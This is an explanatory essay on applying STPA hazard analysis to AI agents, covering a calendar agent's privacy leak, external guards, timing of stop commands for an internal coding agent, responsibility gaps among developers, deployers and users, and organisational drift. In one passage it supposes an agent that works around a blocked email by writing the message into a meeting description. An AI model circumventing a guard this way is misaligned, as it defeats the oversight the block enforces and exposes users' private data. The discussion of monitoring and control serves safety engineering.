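The Mars lander's engineers wrote the right requirement but failed to carry it over from one document to another, and the developers of the health-care program never wrote a requirement about patients' needs. STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, aims to find such requirements before an accident occurs. It starts from the outcomes people want to avoid and derives from them what each controller must and must not do.

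*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an AI agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar. The agent has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment, although nobody has attacked the agent and all three tools are working.

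### From losses to constraints

The analyst first asks who has a stake in the system and what they value, then turns each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is the disclosure of private information. People who attend the user's meetings value timely notice, so another loss is learning too late that a meeting has moved. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components or causes at this stage. An analyst who starts from "the model writes a careless email" may never consider other ways private information could get out.

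The analyst next names the hazards. For the calendar agent, one hazard is that someone has details of an event they do not attend. Another is that a meeting has moved and an attendee does not know. The first does no harm if the event is a haircut, but a condition counts as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing hazards, because "the agent sends an unsafe email" does not specify what would make the email unsafe.

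A safety constraint is the negation of a hazard. For the calendar agent, the constraints are that nobody may receive details of an event they do not attend, and that every attendee must learn of a change in time. Analysts also write constraints for when a hazard occurs anyway. If two aircraft come too close, for example, the system must detect it and keep them from colliding. Such a fallback is weak for the calendar agent, because nobody can make Bob forget what he has read, so most of the effort should go into preventing the disclosure.

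### Testing each control action

The second step is to draw the control structure. Doshi and colleagues go straight from losses to requirements, but the missing steps are easy to fill in for such a small system. The user gives the agent instructions and approvals. The agent sends commands to the calendar and the email service, receives event details and confirmations from them, and reports to the user.

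For each controller, the analyst lists its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and the feedback that would provide that information. In Leveson and Thomas's example, an aircraft's brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect one. To keep the appointment from Bob, the calendar agent needs information on whether Bob is attending it and whether its details are private. The calendar lists attendees but may have no way to mark an event as private. The user also lacks feedback if the agent shows them the new meeting time but not the email, and their approval then can't prevent the disclosure.

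In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could lead to a hazard in each of four ways.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the action "email an attendee about a moved meeting" |
|---|---|
| Not taken | The agent moves a meeting and does not email one of the attendees |
| Taken | The agent emails Bob details of an appointment he does not attend |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent emails the new time after the meeting's old start time |
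| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not apply, because sending one email has no duration |

The last row applies to actions that continue over time, such as giving the agent access to the calendar. The agent needs to see the day's events to find a free slot, but if it can still see them while it writes to Bob, the access has lasted too long.

Each entry has to state the circumstances that make the action unsafe, since emailing Bob is usually harmless. An analyst cannot remove an entry on the grounds that a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might fail. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. That is true of the ways a single action can go wrong, but the analyst may still have missed an action or a circumstance.

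### Finding the scenarios behind an unsafe action

The fourth step is to work out why an unsafe control action might happen, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) organises this search around four questions, which also apply to the calendar agent.

The controller could do the wrong thing with correct information. For example, the agent might be told that the appointment is private and still mention it to give Bob a polite explanation. The controller could also act on missing, late or false information. For example, the calendar might return the appointment's title without marking it as private. The right command could fail to get through, for example if the email service never delivers the notice. The command could also arrive and still not work, for example if Bob is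 on a flight and reads the notice too late.

These scenarios need different remedies. A check on outgoing email would stop the polite explanation, and privacy marks in the calendar would supply the missing information. A delivery report would reveal the lost notice, and a rule against moving meetings at short notice would help with the flight. Training the model to be more discreet would help with the first scenario and perhaps the second, but not the others.

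### A constraint that software can enforce

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements. Emails about an event must contain only its essential details and nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly notify all other attendees of any change. A model can try to follow these requirements, but a conventional program cannot check whether a detail is "essential", so they restate both in terms of data and tools. An event's details are private to its attendees, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. An email may contain only information its recipient is entitled to see. Each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

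In their design, software outside the agent intercepts every tool call before it takes effect. It blocks some information flows, requires others, allows some without asking the user, and asks the user about doubtful cases. The design limits how often the user is asked because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

The rule about derived information is stricter than it looks. Suppose the software attaches to each piece of information the set of people who may see it. For the appointment this set is {user}, and for the meeting it is {user, Bob}. A text that draws on both may go only to people who are in both sets:

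{user} ∩ {user, Bob} = {user}

A language model's output can depend on anything it has read. Once the agent has read the appointment, the software must therefore treat everything the agent writes as possibly based on it. The software will block any email to Bob, even one that gives only the new time, so enforcing the privacy rule prevents the agent from sending the notice that the other rule requires.

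Doshi and colleagues suggest having the software hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, having the agent use approved templates, or asking the user to confirm the message. In each case, a person rather than the software has to decide that Bob may know the new time, even though that time depends on a private appointment. The software can then apply that decision consistently.

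The rule about notifying attendees is harder to enforce by interception. A program can block a forbidden email, but if the agent never writes the notice, the program has nothing to intercept and would have to send a notice itself or undo the change.

The software also depends on labels describing what each tool can do, how confidential its data are, and how far to trust its output. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes such information optional, and Doshi and colleagues propose requiring it. A label could also read "unsure", which would prompt a question to the user. The labels are the enforcing software's process model, so if one is wrong, the software will make the same mistake every time. Treating every event as private to its attendees is a good default because it works even if nobody has labelled the event, though it would still fail if the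 attendee list were wrong.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a simplified description of the agent and its tools, written in Alloy, a language with an analyser that checks every sequence of steps up to a chosen length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants. This shows that the rules allow useful work and prevent the leak in the simplified system, if the labels are right. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

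### What analysts have found in AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), an early adaptation of STPA to AI, applied the method to three systems: a Dutch program that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses automatically, and a type of image generator that artists use for storyboards. The four steps of STPA still applied, but the analysts had to interpret them differently.

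One difficulty was deciding which part controls which. The sepsis program gives doctors feedback if they are free to ignore its alerts, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to act on each one. An audit of the program alone could find its accuracy acceptable and miss the hazard of a doctor misunderstanding an alert and making a wrong diagnosis.

Rismani and colleagues also found a type of scenario in which an AI system's abilities change, but its safeguards may not be updated to match. The abilities can change when the developer retrains the system or when people put it to new uses. They say traditional STPA seldom considers this type of scenario because it deals with systems whose abilities stay fixed. An analysis of the calendar agent would have to be repeated if its supplier replaced the model, even if the three tools stayed the same.

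Some of the losses they list for the image generator, such as loss of creativity and loss of diversity, are hard to turn into enforceable rules. An analyst can write that the generator must not make artists' work more alike, but a program that inspects one image at a time can't tell whether this is happening. Naming such a loss may still lead a company to study the generator's effects over months.

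Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent that an AI developer uses internally. They based their model of a generic company on public documents, so their findings are not claims about any particular developer. The agent changes the company's code under the supervision of an oversight team and the company's software engineers. The losses they consider include theft of intellectual property and loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure.

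One of their unsafe control actions is a stop command that arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output. This can happen even if no component fails and the agent does not resist. The warning may sit in a queue, or the oversight team may see the need to stop the agent but have to wait for the company's decision procedure. Other automated systems may also have already picked up the agent's work, so stopping the agent does not stop the effects.

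The problem is timing. Let *d* be the time from the harmful action until a warning reaches the team, *p* the time the team needs to decide, *s* the time the stop takes to work, and *h* the time from the harmful action until the harm is irreversible. The stop can prevent the harm only if *d* + *p* + *s* is less than *h*. If these delays are 10, 15 and 1 minutes, the agent stops after 26 minutes, which is 21 minutes too late if its changes go live after 5.

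The company can shorten the delays, or it can lengthen *h* by holding the agent's changes for half an hour before releasing them. Carlucci and colleagues write the second option as a constraint that the system must slow the agent down or hold its output when the agent works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene. Software outside the model can enforce this without judging whether any change is harmful, though the delay helps only if someone notices a harmful one in time. Using two other methods, they also found duties that public documents assign to nobody and ways in which ordinary work could erode the controls.

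### How far to trust an STPA analysis

Two competent analysts may produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues say that others working from the same documents would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They used one instance of a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and another to group them into a few dozen types, and they warn that this could have skewed the list. Rismani and colleagues recommend using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. In their study, the lead author carried out all three analyses, and the co-authors and outside experts then checked them.

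The evidence on coverage comes mainly from STPA's own developers. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some comparisons, the system had suffered an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA identified its cause. For details, Leveson and Thomas refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STAMP workshops. Finding more scenarios than an older method does not show how many scenarios both methods missed.

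There is also some evidence from AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, cite analysts who applied STPA to a program that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and who found previously unrecognised hazards in both. A direct comparison of methods would be more convincing. Researchers could give several teams the same AI agent before its release and equal time to analyse it, with half the teams using STPA and half using another method. After a year, the researchers could count how many of the agent's actual incidents each team had predicted.

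STPA also produces no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas do not consider this a defect, because software and people have no stable failure rates. They suggest ranking findings by the severity of the losses they could cause. Severity does little to separate the findings of Carlucci and colleagues, because seven of their eight hazards can lead to loss of human control over code or infrastructure. They declined to rank their findings, because estimating likelihoods would require incident and review records that only developers hold. A company that can afford ten safeguards will therefore need other evidence to decide which of the dozens of scenarios to address.

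### Systems with no fixed use

Every step of the calendar analysis relied on knowing what the agent was for. Its purpose determined whose losses mattered, its three tools limited the control actions, and the attendee lists determined who could see what. Doshi and colleagues restricted their approach to agents with a specific task because it is hard to state precise safety requirements for an agent that may do anything.

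Dobbe sees this as a basic problem with general-purpose AI. Leveson uses the term "curse of flexibility" for the lack of physical limits on what programmers can add to software. Dobbe calls generative AI the epitome of this curse, since developers offer a single model for countless uses and can't fully explain how it works. When problems appear, competition encourages companies to add another layer of software rather than reconsider the design. The people who build the model also have little contact with the doctors or engineers who know what must not happen where it is used.

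Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. A model's safety requirements have to come from the context in which people use it. If a model is meant for every context, there is no specific context from which to derive its requirements, so nobody can properly call it safe.

This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe for all uses, but it does not show that a product containing a general-purpose model must be unsafe. The calendar agent may run on a model that can also write poetry and code, but the agent can affect the outside world only by changing events and sending emails. Dobbe answers "in some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and recommends using simpler models in many safety-critical settings. That advice is most persuasive when the danger comes from what the model says, such as a wrong diagnosis that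 a patient acts on. A company has less reason to give up the more capable model when the danger comes from an action that software can check.

How much the flexibility matters also depends on the agent's tools. Suppose the company gives the calendar agent a command line, which can run any program. "Run a command" could then mean sending an email, deleting a file or buying something, so the analyst learns little from the list of control actions. The analyst can still write constraints on resources, such as which files the agent may change, which addresses it may contact and how much it may spend. Software can enforce these without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Constraints that depend on meaning, such as a rule against misleading customers, are harder for software to enforce.

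*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two largely separate practices. *Downstream safety* is traditional safety engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people use it. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail residents, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy during maintenance. In *upstream safety*, AI developers test a general model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, before they know most of its uses.

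Engineers have some experience analysing parts that have no fixed use. One of the three advised on an electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle alone, or in other arrangements. Analysing the possible arrangements was harder than analysing one actual car. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor, and users keep inventing new ones.

McDermid and colleagues point out that the abilities developers test for are not hazards in the engineer's sense. A model that can obtain computing power and run copies of itself might use that ability to do serious harm or to search for signs of cancer. But tests by the model's developer can reveal dangers that a company building a product with it would be unlikely to look for. A hospital that wants help writing letters, for example, has little reason to test whether the model could help someone make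 a weapon.

McDermid and colleagues suggest connecting the two practices by having upstream testers describe the general ways a model fails, so that downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in their own product. For example, if a model may do badly on inputs unlike its training data, an engineer could ask whether the differences between French and German road signs would lead a self-driving car to choose a dangerous path. If a developer reported that its model often adds explanations nobody requested, the calendar company would have reason to suspect a leak. McDermid and colleagues present this as a subject for research, and it may be difficult to find categories that are general enough for the developer and specific enough for the engineer.

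### Putting guards around an untrusted model

Bloomfield and Rushby assume that engineers can't understand an AI model well enough to give strong assurance of its behaviour, so they would rather make the system's safety depend on the model as little as possible. In their example of a nuclear plant, one system runs the plant, a second intervenes to keep it within a safe range, and a third shuts it down if it leaves that range. The strong safety case rests on the shutdown system. The second system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are disruptive and expensive.

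In an AI system, the untrusted model would do the work, and a simple conventional program, backed by strong evidence that it is reliable, would be able to override the model. A second AI system could catch some of the model's errors before the conventional program has to intervene.

The guard's weak point is the information it receives. A conventional guard in a car can brake for anything its radar detects, but it may not be able to distinguish a child from a cardboard box, so it brakes hard for both. Engineers could give it the more detailed output of the AI vision system. But even if they proved that the guard always responds correctly to that output, it would still miss any pedestrian that the vision system had missed.

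The calendar guard largely avoids this difficulty because it tracks where information came from and does not have to interpret the email. A guard that had to detect a subtle hint of illness in ordinary prose would probably need its own language model, which would also make errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby are pessimistic about guards that apply general rules to a general-purpose model. If someone asks a model to rewrite an essay, for example, the guard may be unable to tell whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that such guards can't provide automatic protection or assurance, although general rules may help people who add controls to a specific application. Their pessimism rests partly on the view that language models have no understanding of the world, which has become less plausible since they wrote. The essay example does not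 depend on that view, because a more intelligent guard that saw only the essay would still lack the facts needed to distinguish the two cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby are more hopeful about systems with a specific function. An analyst can often find the hazards by asking how a careless or malicious person could do harm in the same job, or what harmful behavior a person could learn from others. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, and within a day hostile ones had taught it to produce racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen this. A narrow function also removes some hazards. For example, a medical advice service has no need to let users ask about chemical weapons.

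### Enforced constraints and trained rules

Developers also write rules for models to learn. When Bloomfield and Rushby discussed the constitution that Anthropic used to train Claude, it was a list of a few dozen instructions, such as choosing the response that most respects everyone's privacy. They wanted an assured guard outside the model, rather than the model itself, to enforce such a document.

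Anthropic replaced that list in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the new document mostly gives reasons for acting in certain ways, and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. This makes external enforcement harder, because a program can't check an email against a reason. But reasons may help in situations that nobody listed. A model that has learned why medical matters are private might leave the appointment out of a shared document or a phone call, even if the analyst had thought only of email.

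An enforced constraint covers fewer situations but gives a stronger guarantee in those it covers. Suppose a company's agents send a million emails a year, and training has reduced disclosures to one in 10,000 emails. The company can expect 100 disclosures a year, or one if a guard stops 99 per cent of them. This holds only if the guard catches future disclosures at the same rate as in testing. An event with a vague title and a wrong attendee list could mislead both the model and the guard, so the company should check whether they fail on the same cases.

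The new constitution also says that when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally put safety first, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is also a reason not to rely on the trained rule alone, since training that gave a model flawed values might also have failed to teach it to respect oversight.

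Suppose a developer also trains its model to accept shutdown, and to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Accepting shutdown does not speed up a stop command that is waiting for a manager's approval. In the timing example, even an instant stop would save only one of the 26 minutes, so the company would still need to hold the agent's changes. The rule against workarounds is more useful to the designer of a guard. If the guard blocks an email to Bob and the agent reports that it could not notify him, the user can decide what to do. An agent that works around the block might put the same message in the meeting's description, where Bob would read it, and the guard would not stop this if the analyst had considered only email.

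## Overlapping and missing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

A safeguard around an AI agent can fail because the company running the agent and the developer of its model each believe the other has already dealt with the problem. In STAMP, controllers that are each competent can still fail together in two ways. Each may leave a task to the others, as in this case, or they may give conflicting commands.

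*Engineering a Safer World* draws on the accident researcher Leplat, who suggested that such failures are most likely where two controllers act on the same process or where their separate processes meet. At one steelworks, a signal told transport workers the state of the blast furnace. When it stopped working, nobody repaired it because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do so. Similarly, the wrong constant that led to the loss of the Milstar satellite went undetected because every group involved in testing assumed that another group had run the software with the actual flight data.

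Leplat also cites a study of the steel industry in which 67 per cent of the technical incidents that damaged equipment happened where groups worked on the same thing, although such work was a small part of the total. Shared work may be harder, so the figure does not prove that sharing caused the incidents. Another researcher, Faverge, linked these failures to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. The two steelworks departments had a common manager, but an AI developer, the company that deploys its model and that company's customers often have none and are bound only by contracts and the law.

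### The collision over Überlingen

Conflicting commands led to a mid-air collision on the night of 1 July 2002. A Tupolev airliner was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed near the German town of Überlingen. A Swiss control centre in Zurich was responsible for that airspace.

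Each aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders and radar data.

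The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations and was busy with a delayed Airbus. The controller did not know that maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert on the radar screen. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, as they began to descend, TCAS issued a climb command to them and a descend command to the Boeing's crew.

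The Boeing's captain followed the TCAS instruction. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see what TCAS had advised, repeated the instruction to descend and went back to handling the Airbus. When the Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, a call from the Airbus on the other frequency drowned out part of the message. The Boeing and the Tupolev collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

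Either command alone would probably have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the Tupolev had climbed as TCAS advised, the two would have moved apart. The Tupolev's operations manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the Boeing operator's manual instructed pilots to follow TCAS. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that investigators concluded both crews were following procedures as their airlines had taught them. The BFU still lists the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause, along with the controller's late instruction.

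The accident also involved a gap in control. A controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by telephone. According to the FAA, the Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required coordination with the responsible controller first. That left the Karlsruhe controller without the authority to act on the alert, while the responsible controller in Zurich lacked the information in it.

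The BFU recommended that pilots always follow TCAS, even when a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so is too dangerous. It also recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS advice to controllers, so that they know what the pilots have been told to do.

### Who can prevent an irreversible change

Dobbe applies the elements of Leveson's control loop (goal, control action, feedback and process model) to AI systems. These elements also provide a practical way to check how several parties share responsibility for one constraint.

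Suppose a clerk in an online shop uses an AI agent that can edit customer records. One company developed the model, and the shop's technical department deployed it. The constraint is that the agent must not make irreversible changes to customer data without confirmation. The table shows a plausible arrangement.

| Party | Can see | Can do | Is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behaviour in its own tests, but not the shop's database or backups | Train the model to ask before deleting data, or release a new version | Only the incidents that the shop reports |
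| Deployer (technical department) | Permissions, logs and backups, but not each request as it happens | Restrict permissions, delay changes and restore backups | What the developer publishes about the model in general |
| User (clerk) | The agent's question and its summary of the change | Confirm or refuse the change | That the agent will ask before important changes |

The clerk asks the agent to tidy up the records, and the agent asks whether to merge 212 duplicate accounts. The clerk agrees. The merge overwrites the customers' older addresses, and the shop has no backup of them. The agent obeyed the constraint as written by getting confirmation first, but the clerk did not know that the merge could not be undone.

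The gap is in the clerk's row, because the clerk has the authority to refuse but not the feedback that would give a reason to refuse. The technical department could have discovered that there was no backup, but it did not see the question. Each party also had some reason to rely on the others. The developer expected businesses to keep backups, the technical department expected the model to ask, and the clerk expected a warning before anything permanent. The coding agents that treated missed sepsis cases as outside their task left a similar gap. The clerk was the last person who could stop the automated system, as was the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018.

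The technical department could give the clerk the missing information by having a program check for a usable backup and, if there is none, state in the question that the merge will permanently erase 212 addresses. Alternatively, the department could have a database administrator, who has the information, decide on any change without a backup. Training the model to be more careful would help only if the model could also check the backups.

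A change by one party can also reopen the gap. If customers complain that the model asks too many questions, the developer may train the next version to ask only about changes that look risky. That could improve most products but would weaken the shop's main safeguard, and the technical department might not find out until something went wrong.

Two parties can also issue conflicting commands. Suppose the shop starts keeping weekly backups, and a later merge damages some records. The clerk might correct them by hand while the technical department restores last week's copy of the database, which erases the clerk's corrections and a week of orders. As with the two descents over Überlingen, each action makes sense only if the other party does something else.

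### Safety frameworks read as design documents

Carlucci and colleagues looked for such gaps in what AI developers publish about themselves. They used STECA, a method related to STPA that engineers apply to an early description of a system. The analyst checks whether each control loop in the description has a controller, an action, a process to act on and a feedback channel.

AI developers do not publish a description of this kind, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one for the generic company in their STPA analysis. They drew on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as risk reports and laws. The company is both developer and deployer, and its engineers are the users. Even with all three roles inside one company, the documents left some responsibilities unspecified.

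Of the 21 control relationships in their model, four had no named controller. The documents did not say who maintains the policy on what the AI model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, who pauses or restricts the AI model when confidence in it falls, or who reports incidents to the regulator. California's SB 53 requires the risk assessment and the incident reports and makes the company responsible for them, but an outsider can't tell which person or team does the work.

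The documents were much more detailed about enforcement. They described access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach. But they did not specify who writes or updates the policies that these mechanisms enforce. A sandbox can work as designed while enforcing an outdated list of permitted websites. Code reviewers check one change at a time, so they may not notice the combined effect of many small exceptions.

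Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents named an executive who could allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but no counterpart who could narrow its use. Their own table weakens this finding, because it also gives that executive decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that the documents name nobody responsible for pulling back a model that is already in use.

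A further problem is that the same table lists no feedback channel for either of the executive's decisions. Much like the shop's clerk, the executive has authority but no documented source of the information needed to use it well.

The companies may still have these controls, because, as Carlucci and colleagues stress, internal owners may exist without appearing in public documents. Combining documents from different companies could also hide gaps, because an officer named by one company may fill a role that another leaves empty. The findings are most useful as questions for an auditor to ask. A developer could answer many of them by naming the owner of each duty and the reports they receive. Where the details would help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest giving them to an auditor in confidence.

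### What the EU AI Act assigns to whom

The EU AI Act divides responsibility mainly between *providers* and *deployers*. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls them developers and users, but the terms do not match exactly. A company that builds another firm's model into a product and sells it under its own name is a provider of that product, although engineers would say it deploys the model. The Act's deployer is usually an organisation that uses the product at work, such as a shop rather than its clerk.

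European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the Act also regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. This separation resembles the division between downstream and upstream safety.

The Act's most detailed duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in decisions on public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and must supply instructions. Deployers must follow the instructions and assign competent people to oversee the systems. In STAMP's terms, the provider has to build the feedback channel and the deployer has to assign someone to receive the feedback.

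These duties do not yet apply because an amending law postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into other products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. National authorities have had powers to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026, though in practice a country first has to set up its authority.

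A deployer can also take on a provider's duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways this can happen: the deployer sells someone else's system under its own brand, substantially modifies it, or puts it to a high-risk use. This makes it harder for a company to change a product and leave the original provider answerable for the result. But the company may not have the knowledge it needs to carry out its new duties. If it repurposes a model for hiring, for example, it won't know how the model was trained unless the developer discloses this.

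The shop's agent would probably not count as high-risk, so even in 2028 the law may leave the shop and its supplier to decide much of the division of responsibility in the table.

### Mapping a city's welfare tool

Public bodies have started to publish lists of the algorithms they use, which could help outsiders see who controls what. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Dutch city's register, using the program Avola as its case. Avola applies written welfare law to help caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. It follows explicit rules and does not learn from data, so the difficulties the study found did not depend on an unpredictable model.

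Responsibility for Avola is divided among the contractor that built it, legal experts who check its rules, a manager in the city administration who commissions changes, and caseworkers who make the final decisions. Eight people from the city's staff, civil society organisations and the offices of municipal ombudsmen, who handle citizens' complaints, helped map the system. Their maps then informed an STPA.

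The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongly denied benefits, declining system performance, and citizens being unable to contest a wrong decision. The last is a missing feedback channel. If people can't contest decisions, the city may take a lack of successful complaints as evidence that Avola works. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, and Dobbe argues that the system's design should have included proper ways to challenge the decisions.

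The mapping was small and did not include Avola's developers or people chosen because they had applied for benefits. Still, ombudsmen hear about failures that the program's maintainers may never learn of, so an analyst who interviews only the maintainers is likely to miss some failures.

### Independent checks or one accountable party

One response to these failures is to put a single party in charge of each constraint. Someone would then have been responsible for repairing the steelworks signal or testing the satellite's software with the real data. Kroll and colleagues call for traceable responsibilities, but they also complain that common approaches to AI safety push responsibility onto front-line developers and the people who use the tools. Making the clerk accountable would have the same effect, without giving the clerk any more information.

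The Überlingen collision shows the danger of relying on one controller. The Zurich controller was solely responsible for the whole airspace and noticed the conflict too late. TCAS exists because controllers sometimes miss conflicts until it is too late, and its instructions could have prevented the collision that night. Removing the overlap between TCAS and the controller would have removed that protection.

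The value of a second check depends on how people respond to it. If a developer and a deployer each miss 10 per cent of dangerous changes, and their misses are independent, 1 per cent will get past both. If each becomes less careful because the other is also checking, and misses 40 per cent, 16 per cent will get past both, which is more than the 10 per cent that one careful check would miss.

Overlap also works better when disagreement leaves the system in a safe state. If the developer's model, the shop's software and the clerk can each block a deletion, the record stays when they disagree. Two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop and wait for an answer, so their pilots need a rule about whose command to follow.

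Because the technical department controls the permissions and backups, the shop could therefore make it accountable for the constraint and keep the other two as independent checks. The developer would have to warn the department before changing the conditions under which the model asks for confirmation. Several people could be able to pause the agent, but only the department could widen the agent's permissions. The department would also have to check that pausing is safe at every stage, because an agent stopped halfway through a merge could leave some customers with two incomplete records.

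## How systems move toward the boundary of safe performance

An arrangement that is sound when the shop adopts it can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The technical department might widen the agent's permissions for an urgent repair and forget to narrow them again, or stop testing the backups because the last fifty tests went well. Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that such changes tend to move a system toward the boundary of safe performance. He had spent decades studying industrial safety at a Danish national laboratory, and his work strongly influenced Leveson's view of safety as a control problem.

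### Pressure toward a boundary nobody sees

Rasmussen pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. People have some freedom within these boundaries because no instruction settles every detail of a job. Rasmussen pointed out that civil servants can go on strike by following all their rules.

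People use this freedom to try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movements of molecules in a gas. But managers encourage the variations that cost less, which moves the work away from economic failure. Workers prefer those that take less effort, which moves the work away from an unacceptable workload. Both pressures push the work toward the boundary of safe performance.

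A manager sees the costs every month and workers feel the workload every day, but neither has a comparable measure of how close they are to an accident. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that safety and performance appear to conflict because organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly, over the long term. Suppose a shortcut saves a company an hour a week and raises the yearly chance of an accident from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. The chance of five years without an accident is still about 97.5 per cent, so the company will probably conclude that the shortcut was harmless.

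Layers of safeguards can make the boundary even harder to see. If three independent checks each miss one dangerous fault in ten, one in 1,000 gets past all three. If two of the checks lapse, one in ten gets through, but whoever performs the third check works as before and doesn't notice the difference. Rasmussen concluded that such layers are likely to decay under steady cost pressure.

One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident to decisions about the ship's design, truck loading, passenger numbers, berths and the sailing schedule, made by people in separate departments who were each trying to keep costs down. None of them could easily see how their decisions combined. Rasmussen thought that preventing the act that set off such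 an accident would probably only have delayed it until something else triggered it.

That is hard to prove, because nobody can rerun the voyage. Rasmussen also drew the pattern from court reports on disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, which can't show how many organisations moved toward the boundary and then stopped.

The model helps explain why some remedies achieve less than expected. If engineers widen the safety margin, people tend to use it up, as drivers may do when they get better brakes. A safety campaign counteracts the other pressures only while someone keeps it going. Rasmussen preferred to locate the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work, and let them practise coping near it.

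### How a warning becomes normal

Sometimes people see a warning and get used to it. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to erode them. Engineers found erosion after the second flight, in 1981, studied it, and judged that the seals still had a margin of safety. NASA kept flying, and there was more damage on later flights. On 28 January 1986, *Challenger* took off in unusually cold weather, which made the rubber less able to seal. A joint failed and all seven people aboard died.

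The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. NASA followed its official procedures in accepting damage that deviated from what the designers had originally expected. Each safe return made the damage look more like a normal feature of the shuttle. Kroll and colleagues add that some people in the many teams at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but organisational, economic and political conditions obscured or undermined their concerns.

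The shuttle's 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last one were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If every flight had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent.

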